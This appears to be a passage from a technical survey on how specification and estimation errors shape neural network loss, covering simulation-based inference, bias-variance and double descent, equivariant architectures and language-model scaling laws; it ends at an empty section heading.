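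In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on both synthetic and real tables in more than 6,000 training runs. For each computing budget, they found the best division between a larger network and more training data. The best division for lowering synthetic loss put more of the budget into parameters, while the best division for scores on real tables put more into synthetic data. One plausible reading is that additional parameters partly serve to reproduce details of the simulator that real tables do not share.

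Hog and colleagues then used curves fitted to the smaller runs to predict the results of runs with ten times the compute. The prediction for synthetic loss was almost exact (0.769 predicted, 0.770 observed). For log loss on real tables, the curve predicted 0.289, but the best run reached only 0.309. Loss on real tables was still falling, so these experiments did not reach a floor. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 550,000 parameters in the runs used for fitting. Many of the synthetic test tables had more columns than any training table, so the synthetic loss did not measure only how well a network copied its target.

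Increasing the prior's maximum table size along with the computing budget worked better than limiting the prior to small tables or always allowing larger ones. A small network with little training apparently cannot make use of a broad prior, which agrees with the results of Bouadi and colleagues.

### Estimating the settings of a simulator

Scientists often want to know which simulator settings would explain their data, such as the infection rate behind an epidemic's daily case counts. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) draws settings θ from a prior, simulates data x for each and trains a network to minimise the average of −ln Q(θ | x). The target T is the posterior distribution of θ under the simulator. Rödder and colleagues prove for related networks that the estimates approach the true parameters as the numbers of observations and simulated examples increase. One condition is that the real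 data come from the simulated family.

Two things can go wrong when the simulated data do not match the real data. Suppose a simulator draws an unknown mean from a standard normal distribution and then draws 100 observations around it with a standard deviation of 1, but real observations have a standard deviation of 2. The network receives the average and variance of the observations.

The exact posterior under this simulator has a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the average of a real sample typically differs from the true mean by 0.2. A 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about two-thirds of the time. T itself is overconfident, so a perfect network would be too.

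The network also has an estimation error that neither more simulations nor a larger network would fix. The variance is almost always between 0.6 and 1.5 in the simulations, but about 4 in the real data. The simulator has less than a one in 10^34 chance of producing a value that high, so training does not determine what the network outputs there. Even a billion more simulations would not include such a case. A larger network could fit the simulated cases more closely, but its output at 4 would be just as arbitrary.

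*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) draws a similar contrast between trained networks and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC samples from the posterior without a trained network, so it still converges on the hypothesis closest to the truth, whereas a network trained on bad simulations may not.

### Simulators made wrong on purpose

*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test on a simple problem, estimating a two-dimensional Gaussian mean. The experimenters changed either the prior or the noise model by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell as the change grew, both for ordinary NPE and for a version that used TabPFN as its network. A wrong prior reduced accuracy more than a wrong noise model did. They compared the results with the posterior of the correct model, so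 the scores combine the error in the target with the network's error in approximating it.

Even a small error in a learned model can change a scientific conclusion. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) reports an experiment with a method that estimates the strength of a signal from learned ratios, which show how much more probable an event is under one process than under a reference. The experimenters replaced 5% of each ratio with the ratio for the other process. On data generated from the altered model, the estimates behaved exactly as that model predicted, so a check that used only the altered model would have missed the error. On data from the original simulator, the estimates shifted, and so did the p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be without a signal.

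In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (2022), Cannon, Ward and Schmon compared several methods and several kinds of simulator error. They also tried several remedies, but none prevented failure in every case.

Later repairs have had mixed results. One adds noise to the simulated data during training, so that real data resemble the training data more closely. *MA-SBI* (2026) measures how much of the gap between unrepaired NPE and an ideal reference this repair closes. It closed 97% of the gap for an epidemic model and 99% for a model of how people make quick decisions. On two artificial benchmarks, it closed 20% of the gap in one and widened the gap by 21% in the other. The repair worked where the simulator's error was small and resembled the added noise. Adding noise changes the specification, much as a linear model with a missing feature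 can do better by assuming more noise.

Another method in the same comparison used 500 examples with known parameters to correct the network. It closed the whole gap for the epidemic model but scored −28% on a benchmark where the posterior has two peaks. Because it minimised squared error, it predicted a point between the peaks, just as the single bell curve did in the bus example.

Other fixes aim to improve how the network behaves on unfamiliar data. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, give more weight in training to simulations that resemble the observed data, and combine this with a form of NPE that is robust to incompatible data. This makes NPE somewhat less convenient, because the training now depends on the observed dataset.

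An experiment on real radio measurements suggests that the network's own error can be substantial. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) uses a radio-channel simulator known to be wrong. One network condensed each dataset into a few summary numbers, and another turned these into a posterior. The experimenters then refined the posterior with a form of MCMC that runs new simulations and favours parameter settings whose summaries are close to the observed ones. Predictions improved markedly even though the simulator was unchanged, so at least part of the original error came from the second network. But the refinement accepts approximate matches, which can make it more tolerant of the simulator's errors than the exact posterior, so the improvement does not measure the estimation error precisely.

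### Two gaps in variational autoencoders

Earlier work on variational autoencoders had tried to measure such errors separately. A variational autoencoder has a decoder, which generates data such as images from a few hidden variables z, and an encoder, which estimates z from an image x. The encoder's output q usually has to be a simple distribution, often a Gaussian in which the hidden variables are independent. The exact posterior p(z | x) under the decoder may not have this form.

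Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, used the lower bound L(q) on the log-likelihood ln p(x), which is what training maximises. The bound falls short by exactly the KL divergence from q to the posterior. If q* is the best permitted distribution for one particular image, the shortfall splits into two gaps:

ln p(x) − L(q) = [ln p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)]

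The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from restricting the distribution to the permitted form. The second is the amortisation gap, which arises because one encoder is used for all images. Cremer and his co-authors found q* by optimising the distribution for each image separately, without the encoder. They had to estimate ln p(x), so the approximation gap was also an estimate.

On standard image collections, the encoder often caused more of the error than the permitted form of the approximation did, and a larger encoder reduced its share. For a fixed decoder, the approximation gap corresponds to a specification error and the amortisation gap to an estimation error, although both are measured relative to the decoder's posterior, not the true distribution of images.

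In ordinary training, however, the decoder learns together with the encoder. Cremer and his co-authors found that the decoder adapted to the permitted form of distribution, which made the exact posterior easier to approximate. A small approximation gap therefore did not necessarily mean that the restriction was harmless, because the restriction could have changed the model. The other gap was also hard to interpret, because allowing more flexible distributions, which was meant to relax the specification, also reduced the estimation error. The additional parameters helped the encoder produce better estimates for each image.

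## Experiments on width and architecture with real data

Researchers cannot compute the target predictor T for photographs, but they can compare the losses when they change only a network's width or only the structure built into its design.

### Measuring bias and variance by retraining

Bias and variance are defined over many data sets of the same size, but a researcher usually has only one. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) therefore drew 50 new training sets from the original, allowing repeated examples, and trained a network on each. The spread of the 50 predictions for a test example gave the variance, and the squared distance between their average and the correct label gave the squared bias. They repeated this for networks with one hidden layer of many different widths, using handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10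 photographs and a noisy sine curve.

On every task, bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 training digits. Geman and colleagues had written in 1992 that variance grows with the number of hidden units, but Neal and colleagues re-examined those experiments and found that the neural network measurements did not support the claim. Geman's group had attributed the mismatch to training that had not converged. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, concluded that there had never been strong evidence for such a trade-off in the number of a network's parameters.

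To see where the variance came from, Neal and colleagues split it. With S for the training set and O for the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights,

Var(f) = E_S[Var_O(f)] + Var_S(E_O[f])

E_S[Var_O(f)] measures how much predictions vary between networks trained on the same data from different initializations. Var_S(E_O[f]) measures how much predictions vary between training sets after averaging over initializations. The experiment used 10 training sets and 10 initializations, for a total of 100 networks per width. Once the networks were large enough to fit the data, the variance due to initialization shrank with width, while the variance due to the data rose slowly and levelled off. Extra width therefore reduced the part of the estimation error that comes from initialization.

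With 100 digits, bias fell steadily as width increased when the experimenters tuned the size of the training steps for each width, but not when they used one step size for all widths.

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a larger network, the 34-layer convolutional ResNet34. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in half and trained one network on each half. Half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions for the same image is an unbiased estimate of the variance. If the networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, that output contributes 0.02 to the estimate. They used three random splits, which gave six networks per width, and varied the width from one eighth of the standard width to four times the standard width.

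Bias fell throughout, while variance rose and then fell. The total error fell at every step because the variance was small compared with the bias. Yang and colleagues point out that variance also rose and then fell in the earlier measurements by Neal's group.

They also calculated the curve for a simple case, a linear network with a random, untrained first layer, unlimited data and almost no ridge penalty. If γ is the number of hidden units divided by the number of inputs, then for γ up to 1

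squared bias = (1 − γ)², variance = γ(1 − γ), total = 1 − γ

The variance peaks at γ = ½, where both terms are 0.25, but the total falls in a straight line because the bias drops faster than the variance grows. All of this variance comes from the random first layer, since the data are unlimited.

Neither experiment isolates the specification error, because the measured bias also reflects the limited size of the network and the limited amount of data. Both groups compared predictions with the labels, so any noise in the labels also counts as bias.

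Depth had a different effect from width. Among ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, deeper ones generally had lower bias and higher variance, although the variances differed by only about 0.01. When Yang's group tested the networks on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, the error rose mainly because bias increased. Networks trained on different halves of the data tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging them would have helped little.

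### Double descent and its decline as a puzzle

Adding wrong labels to the training data enlarged the hump in the variance until it was visible in the total error. As the network grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit every training example. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a standard demonstration in which experimenters gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained 18-layer ResNets for up to 4,000 passes through the data.

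At the threshold, a network has few ways to fit all the labels, so a small change in the data can change its predictions a lot. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find one whose predictions vary less with the data. Double descent is therefore compatible with splitting error into bias and variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not imply that larger models always predict better.

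A recent experiment gives strong evidence that the peak comes from estimation error. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. The best possible forecast is then 10% for each of the ten classes, with a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. A network of any width can make this forecast by setting its last layer to zero, so specification error is zero at every width.

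They trained convolutional networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Near the peak, the average loss was 8.659 nats. They then approximated the posterior predictive for the same architecture by adding noise to the training steps, which kept the weights moving among plausible values, and averaging the forecasts of eight such runs. The averaged forecast had a loss of 2.303 nats. The difference of 6.356 nats came from relying on one set of weights that had memorised random labels. With 20% random labels, the averaged forecast again had no pronounced peak.

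The sampling was approximate. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the averaged loss by less than 0.02 nats, but the runs still may not have explored the whole posterior. Averaging ordinary networks also helped. With 20% random labels, averages of 32 or more networks improved steadily with width, but with entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks reduced the peak but did not remove it.

The 2018 to 2020 dispute over whether variance must grow with network size is now mostly of historical interest. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent seldom matters in practice. Regularisation, including early stopping, normally removes it, and it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers. Even without explicit regularisation, experiments may show only part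 of the double descent curve. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports a sweep from 2 to 10,000 hidden units on handwritten digits that reproduced only the part beyond the threshold.

Poor optimisation can also raise a wide network's test error, even when its training error is zero. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units fitted their training data perfectly but had very large test errors. After the experimenters changed the step size and trained for 4,000 passes over the data, the test errors were low.

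### How wide is wide enough

An infinitely wide network under the usual scaling is a fixed kernel, and this limit has performed poorly on images. Aitchison noted that infinite Bayesian networks lagged considerably behind the best finite networks trained with SGD. That comparison changes the training method as well as the width, so it does not isolate the effect of width.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) studied the other limit, under the μP scaling, where features still change at infinite width. They trained networks of many widths, mostly on fresh examples, and compared their losses, internal features and predictions for individual test cases. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks with 128 channels per layer behaved almost exactly like much wider ones for a full pass through the data.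 On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, networks needed about 512 channels to match wider ones for four passes. Transformers trained on the text collection Wikitext-103 needed a width of about 4,000 to do so.

On the harder tasks, networks of different widths had the same loss early in training, when width was not yet limiting it. Their losses then separated, with the narrowest network falling behind first. A designer who compared widths after a short run could therefore see no benefit from a wider network, even though a benefit would appear with longer training.

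Vyas and colleagues also averaged the outputs of many narrow networks to remove the effect of random initialization. The average still did worse than a single wide network. At narrow widths, this systematic shortfall, which they call the bias of narrower width, was much larger than the variance. Averaging several small models therefore does not replace training a larger one on these tasks, and Neal's finding that wider networks depend less on luck in training cannot fully explain why width helps.

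The results were more complicated when the training data was repeated. On a subset of 200,000 images, training losses continued to differ even between the widest networks, but on test images both the shortfall and the variance shrank towards zero as width increased. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 were wrong, the networks clearly overfitted.

The agreement on CIFAR-5m is the closest these experiments come to showing a network reach its target. If doubling the width leaves every prediction nearly unchanged, the remaining loss must come from something other than the width, such as noise, too little training or the architecture. Measuring how much the architecture contributes requires changing it.

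### A head start, a faster rate or a lower floor

Researchers often summarise such comparisons with a fitted curve,

L(C) = E + A / C^γ

where C is the amount of computing used in training. Built-in structure could lower A, which gives a head start by the same factor at every budget (when E is negligible). It could raise γ, so that the advantage grows with scale. Or it could change E, the level the curve approaches.

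Building a correct assumption into a network should not change E if the plain network can also represent the right answer, but building in a false one raises E.

The best-known comparison is between convolutional networks, which are built to treat every position in an image the same way, and vision transformers, which have to learn most of this behavior. Wilson cites measurements in which trained vision transformers responded more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks did. This is possible because practical convolutional networks lose some fine detail when they reduce an image's resolution, and the resulting distortions keep them from treating every position exactly alike. A network can therefore learn a structure that designers once built in, though these measurements don't show how much data or computing the learning required.

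It is also still unclear how much other symmetries help in vision. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) describes vision transformers that build in rotations and reflections, and suggests that this could matter most when data are scarce, but leaves open whether the benefits last at scale.

### Colliding objects

Physical simulations give cleaner comparisons, because their symmetries are exact and there is almost no noise. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, used 400,000 simulated sequences in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The networks had to predict each object's position a moment later. Turning the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, turns the correct answer in the same way. A network whose output always does this is equivariant. Brehmer's group compared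 an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, and fitted these exponents:

| Transformer | Parameters | Length of training | Compute, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 (0.213–0.284) |
| Equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 (0.212–0.267) |

The compute exponents of the equivariant network and the ordinary transformer are compatible, but built-in symmetry gave the equivariant network about half the loss at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. With an exponent of 0.268, the transformer would need about 13 times as much computing to halve its loss. Both fits set the final loss level, E, to zero, which predicted left-out runs best, so they show no difference in that level.

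By contrast, someone who compared only the exponents for parameters would conclude that the ordinary transformer improves faster with size, although it performs worse at every computing budget.

Brehmer and colleagues also reduced the number of distinct examples while keeping the computing budget fixed, and the equivariant network's lead widened. But when they trained the ordinary transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of its examples, a method called data augmentation, it caught up after thousands of passes through the data. Augmentation made no difference when every example was new, so it could make up for missing data but did not remove the equivariant network's advantage at a fixed computing budget. That advantage also depends on measuring computing by an idealised count of operations. In practice, two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in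 training time.

### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect. They compared four network designs that predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which otherwise require compute-intensive quantum calculations. All four use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly receives information from its neighbours, but they treat rotations differently. The training set contained 34 million examples. The table gives the fitted exponents.

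| Network | What it uses to handle rotations | Parameters | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Nothing built in | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | More detailed features that turn with the molecule | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

Ten times as much computing would reduce the plain network's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. On these fits, built-in structure changes how quickly loss falls with added computing, so the gap between the networks grows with scale. A network that improves faster can still have a higher loss at small scales. For example, the fitted curves put eSEN behind GemNet-OC until about 12 × 10^15 operations, a tiny budget. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about small data sets and advises against any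 rule that designers should always or never enforce equivariance.

The fitted E was close to zero for all four networks. The experiments therefore give no sign that the plain network would level off at a higher final loss, though a final loss far below the losses reached so far would not show up in the fit.

To test whether the plain network could learn the symmetry through training, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for wrong answers on rotated copies of each molecule. The compute exponent stayed at about 0.14, while each training step took six times as much compute. They also trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes. The plain network eventually overfitted without augmentation. Adding augmentation restored its original exponent, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

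It is less certain that symmetry itself causes the steeper curves, because the four designs also differ in depth and in how many atoms they consider together. Within eSEN, raising the maximum order of the features from two to four improved the compute exponent even though every version has the same rotational symmetry, so part of the benefit must come from describing angles in more detail. Brehmer's two networks were both transformers and more alike in other respects, which may be why their compute exponents were so similar. The plain network in the force-field study also got worse when it was deeper, so it may not represent designs without symmetry well.

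### The case for leaving structure to the data

The general case against built-in structure comes from Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), where he argued that methods relying on more computing tend to overtake methods relying on human knowledge. Some prominent recent examples support this view. Brehmer and colleagues recount that the teams behind leading models for protein folding and molecular shapes found no benefit from equivariant designs and used data augmentation instead.

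*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that force-field networks without built-in rotational symmetry matched the accuracy and speed of the best equivariant ones when trained on large data sets. They needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, which largely made up for it. So the exponents from the earlier study do not mean that every unconstrained design will perform worse than equivariant ones.

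A different physical constraint was harder to remove. The force on an atom is the slope of the energy, and a network can either calculate it that way or predict it directly. In the 2026 experiments, networks that predicted forces directly could score as well or better on test data but still often did worse in practical use, because the average loss did not measure an error that mattered there.

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) compares augmentation with a method that encourages a transformer's internal features to follow rotations, and shows that the method's advantage can depend on the quantity predicted. For networks with 14 million parameters trained on one million molecules, the encouragement improved every measure. With four million molecules, the two methods predicted energies about equally well, but the advantage for forces remained. Forces may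 be harder to learn from examples because they turn with the molecule, whereas energy does not change.

Data augmentation also works only for changes the trainer thinks to include. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), plain networks trained on only some orientations failed to generalise to the rest, even with 313 times the parameters and 16 times the data. The relative error in how their outputs rotated with their inputs stayed between about 0.34 and 0.73, while the equivariant network's was about 10^−7, the level of rounding error. Plain networks trained with augmentation over all orientations could match the equivariant network's task score but not its exact symmetry. The tests were small, but networks trained on simulations have the same problem with data unlike any in training.

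### Does size itself change the inductive bias?

In Aitchison's Bayesian networks, width changed the specification as well as the capacity. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) gave a reason to expect something similar in ordinary networks. Past the interpolation threshold, small and large networks all fit the training data perfectly, so the larger ones must predict better because of which perfect fit training selects. If SGD tends to select simple fits, the larger networks have found simpler functions despite having more parameters.

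Hubinger did not mean that a file containing all the weights would be shorter. Weights contain a lot of irrelevant noise, and the claim concerns the complexity that would be left without it. Wilson gives this idea a more exact form. Suppose the loss per example lies between 0 and 1, a prior gives the learned function h a probability P(h), and there are n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

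expected loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The bound does not include the number of parameters. If P(h) is 2^−K for a function that takes K bits to describe, then with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the square-root term is about 0.26 for 10,000 bits and 0.08 for 1,000. A large network that compresses well can therefore have a better guarantee than a small one that does not. But the bound is only an upper limit on the loss, and it does not prove that larger networks generally find more compressible functions.

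In the forum replies, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent occurs but doubted that it occurs in most realistic settings, so he distrusted a surprising conclusion drawn from it. A commenter called samsamoa noted that early stopping removes the peak. John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean two different things, smooth or quick to describe. For example, rounding off a network's weights shortens its description without making its function smoother.

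FactorialCode asked whether double descent would also occur with the posterior predictive, or whether it was an artefact of choosing one set of weights. Seven years later, Cheng and Spiegel largely answered this for convolutional networks, since the averaged forecasts in their experiment had no pronounced peak. That weakens the peak as evidence about inductive bias, but it does not refute Hubinger, whose Bayesian sketch involves picking the single most probable hypothesis from a growing set and so leaves room for a peak. Shah replied that the sketch works because the smaller sets leave out the best hypothesis. If so, enlarging the set would correct a wrong specification, not just bring the learned model closer to a fixed target.

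A more direct test compares networks that all fit the data but reached that fit in different ways. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD-trained networks with randomly weighted networks, keeping only those with zero training error. With few training examples, wider networks predicted better because of SGD, not the architecture. Deeper networks predicted worse whether their weights were random or trained, so the cause was the architecture. These results support Hubinger for width but contradict any general claim that more parameters improve the bias.

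His argument covers only networks that reach zero training error. Shah expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to do so on their data, so the argument would not apply to them. Vyas's networks, which mostly saw fresh examples, are closer to that case. On CIFAR-5m, their predictions barely changed with width beyond 128 channels, so neither their capacity nor their effective inductive bias can have changed much. On harder tasks, networks of different widths continued to differ, and the experiments do not distinguish the effects of a better inductive bias from those of greater capacity.

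When size changes the bias, the specification can change even if the architecture keeps the same name. Analysts can still define T as the predictor of the infinitely wide network with the same scaling and training rule, and count every difference from it as estimation error. But then a loss that falls as networks grow no longer shows that the smaller networks lacked capacity. Some of them may have been able to represent the better function even though training did not select it.

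## Fitted loss curves of language models

Training a large language model costs too much for developers to try many sizes, so they train small ones, fit a curve to the losses and extrapolate. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is the average log loss per token. The best-known curve is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants chosen to fit the curve to the measured losses.

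### Two shrinking terms and a constant

A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters. If α is 0.34, using ten times as many parameters reduces it by 54%. B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little training text, and it likewise shrinks as D grows. Both terms are part of the estimation error.

E is the loss that the curve approaches as N and D both go to infinity. It is the sum of the noise floor and the specification error, although researchers usually call it the irreducible loss. If a fit gives E = 1.7 nats, the text may be that unpredictable. A forecaster who knew the true distribution and had read the whole document may also lose only 1.4 nats, with the other 0.3 coming from a design that shows the network only the last few pages. The fitted curve cannot distinguish these cases if the measured losses are the same.

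E also depends on how people train the network. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe. The recipe includes the optimiser, the regularisation and the method for choosing the settings. Changing any of these can change all five constants.

### How the early laws extrapolated

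Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a law of this kind in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the formula above in 2022. Hoffmann's formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model his group trained. According to Jeon and Van Roy, both groups trained many small models, dividing each computing budget between parameters and tokens in different ways. They then found the best division for each budget and extended the trend to larger budgets. Hoffmann's group tested models with N × D from about 10^18 to 10^22 and extrapolated to about 10^24.

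The shape of the curve was partly a guess, which Kaplan's group based on small experiments and Hoffmann's group on an informal mathematical argument. Jeon and Van Roy later derived an upper bound on the error in a simplified setting. For large compute budgets, minimising this bound means increasing parameters and training data in proportion, as Hoffmann's group had recommended. Jeon and Van Roy used an infinitely wide network as the source of the data because, with a source of finite complexity, extra parameters would stop helping at some size, whereas real language models improve steadily as they grow.

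Hoffmann's group recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter and assumed that the network would see each piece of text once. That assumption is becoming harder to keep. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text, grows fourfold each year. Developers may therefore have to train ever larger networks on much the same text. The Chinchilla law implies that, with D fixed, a larger network always does better, but Kaplan's group had already seen the loss eventually rise with size.

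### The same text with several different limits

Kim and colleagues trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. By the Chinchilla rule, that much text suits a network of about 10 million parameters, but their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion.

They began with the standard recipe of training on the same text several times. For a network of 300 million parameters, extra passes at first lowered the loss on unseen text, then raised it as the network overfitted. They then tuned the number of passes and the size of the training steps separately for each network. Even so, ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter network did worse than the one with 600 million. The 200 million tokens of text therefore seem to be too few for the largest network.

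Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier fitted a law for repeated text, which implied that more passes over the text never raise the loss. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's group removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting the law. The smoothness of a published curve can therefore depend on which runs the analysts kept.

The next change was to tune the weight decay, which developers commonly set to 0.1. The best values here were 0.8 for the smallest network, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest. With this tuning, the loss fell at every increase in size and closely followed

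L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The second term roughly halves whenever the size doubles. At 1.4 billion parameters only about 0.04 nats of it are left, so on this fit a much larger network could gain almost nothing more. The fit has three constants and rests on four network sizes, but repeating the runs with three random seeds moved the asymptote by at most 0.02. The steady improvement also agrees with the theory of wide networks, in which a well-tuned penalty keeps extra features from doing harm.

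Kim and colleagues then stopped enlarging the network and trained several networks of 300 million parameters, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples. They averaged the networks' logits, the scores from which a network calculates its probabilities. The loss of this average approached 3.34 as they added networks. An average of three networks, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single network of unlimited size.

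They had chosen settings that suited a single network. The best settings for an average of many networks used more passes and less weight decay, which made each network overfit more on its own. These settings lowered the asymptote to 3.27. Increasing both the number of networks and the size of each lowered it further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that result.

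Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of another, provides the clearest evidence that size was not the obstacle. Kim and colleagues distilled an average of eight networks into a single network of 300 million parameters. The single network kept 83% of the average's improvement and had a loss below 3.43, so a network of that size can represent a better predictor than the regularised recipe would find with unlimited parameters.

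The loss at which larger networks stop improving thus depends on the training procedure as well as the data. The training and test text stayed the same, so noise cannot explain any of the 0.16-nat difference between 3.43 and 3.27. Some of that difference may come from estimation error rather than a wrong specification. Weight decay acts roughly like a prior in favour of small weights, so changing it changes the specification. But averaging mainly removes the error of relying on one random training run, which is an estimation error that extra parameters may leave in place.

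Vyas and colleagues found that an average of narrow networks did worse than one wide network. Their networks trained mostly on fresh examples, so the errors came mainly from narrowness, which all the networks shared. When networks train on the same text many times, each one probably memorises different chance details, so averaging can cancel more of the error.

### Changing what the network predicts

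Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the prediction task. The usual language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides.

In principle, this change imposes no hard restriction. The probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities, and the product is the same whatever order the tokens are predicted in. A large enough network of either kind can therefore represent any distribution over texts of a given length. With unlimited text and perfect training, both should reach the same minimum loss.

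When text is limited, the two designs tend to favor different solutions. One design hides different tokens on every pass over the text, so repeated text still yields new training tasks, which could delay overfitting. But its network has to learn to predict tokens in many orders instead of one, which is harder and may need more computation.

The usual training objective for a masked diffusion model gives only an upper bound on its log loss. If a left-to-right model has a loss of 3.43, a diffusion model with a bound of 3.40 is certainly better, but one with a bound of 3.46 could be better or worse. A fair comparison also requires tuning each design separately. In the experiment of Kim and colleagues, the standard weight decay was a poor setting for a left-to-right model, so a comparison using that setting would have overstated the gains from the diffusion design.

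### A law with a best size

Bryant and Liu wanted a single formula that covers repeated data and overfitting. They identify three faults in the Chinchilla law. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, although a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. At fixed D, the predicted loss never rises with N, so the law cannot describe overfitting. The law also uses the same symbol for the number of different examples and the number of examples seen in training, which differ when training repeats data.

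They write D for the number of different examples and T for the total number seen, counting repeats. (This T is a number, unrelated to the target predictor.) Their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats. The quantity h combines all the shortages. The loss is E when h = 0, is halfway between E and L₀ when h = 1, and approaches L₀ as h grows.

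The three terms of h stand for undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting. Undercapacity, a/N^α, falls as the network grows. Undertraining, b/T^β, falls with every example seen, new or repeated. Overfitting, cN^γ/D^δ, rises as the network grows and falls only with new examples.

If the network can repeat its data without limit, the undertraining term disappears. The best size then minimises the sum of a falling and a rising term. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

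N* = (αa/γc)^(1/(α+γ)) × D^(δ/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, a larger network has a higher loss even with unlimited computing. If α, γ and δ were all 0.5, N* would grow as the square root of D, so a hundred times as much data would make N* ten times as large. The loss at N* is above E and falls towards E only with more data. In Bryant and Liu's experiment on 60,000 handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. Early stopping would not remove this minimum, because they recorded the lowest loss each network reached during training.

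They also tested how well the law extrapolates. They trained four kinds of network on images, fluid flow and children's stories, and added five collections of published language-model results. From each of the nine data sets they held out either the runs with the most compute or the runs with the most data, and predicted them from the rest. Their law had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests. In those tests, the median error of the best of the five older formulas was typically 1.5 times as large. The two exceptions were the runs with the most compute on children's stories and the runs with the most data on handwritten digits.

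This is good evidence that the law is useful, but weaker evidence that a best size must exist. Bryant and Liu chose the formula so that an infinitely large network with finite data would do no better than guessing, which implies a best size whenever c and γ are above zero. The theory of wide networks gives no reason to expect performance to fall to that level, and infinitely wide networks can learn a great deal from finite data. Kim and colleagues also found no rise in loss up to 1.4 billion parameters once they tuned the weight decay for each size. The results are compatible if c depends on the training recipe, as Bryant and Liu say all the constants do. A better recipe would then make c smaller and increase the best size, N*, perhaps beyond any size anyone can train.

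### What small models miss even with unlimited data

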